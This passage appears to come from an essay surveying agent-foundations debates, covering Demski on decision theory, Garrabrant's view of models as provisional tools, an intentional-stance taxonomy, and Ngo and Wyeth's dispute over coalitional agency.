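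This comparison is fair only if the beliefs the problem supplies match what happens when the procedure is in use. Demski contrasts the transparent boxes with a problem about a hidden condition that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, so if everyone follows it, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the condition. Someone who knows they follow the theory can't believe the problem's statistics apply to them, so Demski considers the problem a defective test of the theory.

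In his other argument, Demski describes an agent as a collection of related decisions that serve a shared purpose, as a shark's skin and a chinchilla's teeth serve the whole animal. On this view, good advice shouldn't set the parts of an agent against one another. Taking the small box is best for someone who sees that the other box is empty, but a disposition to take it is bad for the agent as a whole.

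Demski concedes that his approach has a drawback. To compare whole policies, an agent needs to know its original beliefs, and it isn't clear what counts as a real person's original beliefs. For example, they might or might not include mathematical truths that the person learned later. An agent using causal or evidential decision theory needs only its current beliefs. A defender of the "different questions" view could add that Demski's standard, average success across a whole problem, already favours judging policies.

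### Primitive objects as provisional tools

Garrabrant takes a practical view of primitive objects and looks for something more basic only when one causes trouble. He told Filan in the same conversation that he keeps using models that are obviously wrong as long as they give him good ideas. He said he still sometimes pictured one of Pearl's graphs when thinking about factored sets, which he had developed as an alternative. Kosoy and Appel also changed primitives when they moved from an agent outside its environment to programs inside the universe, but they kept the mathematics of sets of distributions. These changes are easier to understand if the objects are tools than if each expresses a settled belief about agents.

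*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) takes this further by treating agency as a way of modelling a system, rather than looking for a property that all agents share. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we treat something as an agent when this helps us predict it. A chess player facing a computer, for example, does better to assume that it is trying to win than to work through its code. On this view, we attribute memory or an understanding of other minds to a system because doing so compresses a complicated description into a useful one. The question about Alice and the team then becomes which description predicts more at a given level of detail.

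But tools can also make conflicting predictions. Two models may fit everything a system has done so far and still predict different responses when someone tries to switch it off. At most one of them is right, even if the other is convenient. Researchers can also disagree about when a tool has failed. Garrabrant told Filan that Demski was building on logical induction, while Garrabrant wanted to rebuild its foundations, because it assumes time and he didn't yet know what time was.

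### Are agents made of smaller agents?

Richard Ngo disagrees with Wyeth more directly about what agents are. In 2025 he proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that themselves consist of smaller subagents. He wants a theory that applies equally well to countries, companies, people and parts of a mind.

Ngo begins with a problem about merging two agents. Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and twice as much cake is twice as good. They have ten cakes and want to form a team that maximizes expected utility. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under plausible assumptions the team must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities:

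w × (Alice's cakes) + (1 − w) × (Bob's cakes)

If w is above one half, Alice gets every cake, and if it is below one half, Bob does. At exactly one half, the team doesn't care who gets them. Alice and Bob might prefer a fair coin toss to any of these arrangements, but the team can never rank the toss above both of its outcomes, because its value is the average of theirs. Ngo, like Garrabrant, concludes that rational agents needn't always maximize expected utility. This conflict passes the test because Ngo's view implies that a rational team can strictly prefer the coin toss, which standard theory rules out.

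Several readers defended the standard theory. One pointed out that Alice and Bob could agree to give all the cake to whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply. Before they know who that is, each can expect more cake than a fair split would give them. A weighted sum can also recommend sharing if extra cake becomes less valuable the more they have. Ngo answered that agreeing to give one person all the cake gives both a reason to lie about costs and the loser a reason to break the deal. He prefers procedures that people have no reason to cheat, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece.

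Wyeth objected that if every agent consists of smaller agents, the division never ends. He also pointed to chess programs that search through possible moves using a fixed measure of success and have no subagents. Ngo replied that the division ends at subagents whose tasks, such as picking up a cup, are so simple that they don't require new concepts.

Wyeth's favourite example is the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that many people mistake for a single jellyfish. The organisms work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behaviour without knowing about them. Wyeth expects the same of any highly optimized agent, because subagents waste effort when they work against each other. Ngo thinks some disagreement inside an agent is useful. One part may propose a clever plan, and another may find no specific flaw in it but still recognise it as the kind of plan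 that usually fails. The chess program Stockfish can do without such warnings because it calculates so many moves ahead. Ngo doubts that even a significantly superhuman agent could plan that precisely in the real world.

Wyeth and Ngo disagree less about perfect agents. Wyeth defends AIXI as a standard of performance and doesn't claim that real agents work like it internally, while Ngo accepts that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents become alike as they approach perfection. Their dispute is about imperfect agents and about whether a team may prefer a coin toss. The starting objects don't settle either question, since a coalition and a single maximizer can both follow policies over the same histories.

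Kosoy and Appel's arguments have since made Wyeth less confident that an agent inside our universe can ever have the true environment among its hypotheses. He now thinks Bayesian theory may not be the best foundation for studying agents, but he still isn't convinced that coalitions are the right replacement. Ngo accepts that his proposal needs much more mathematics before it becomes a meaningful theory.
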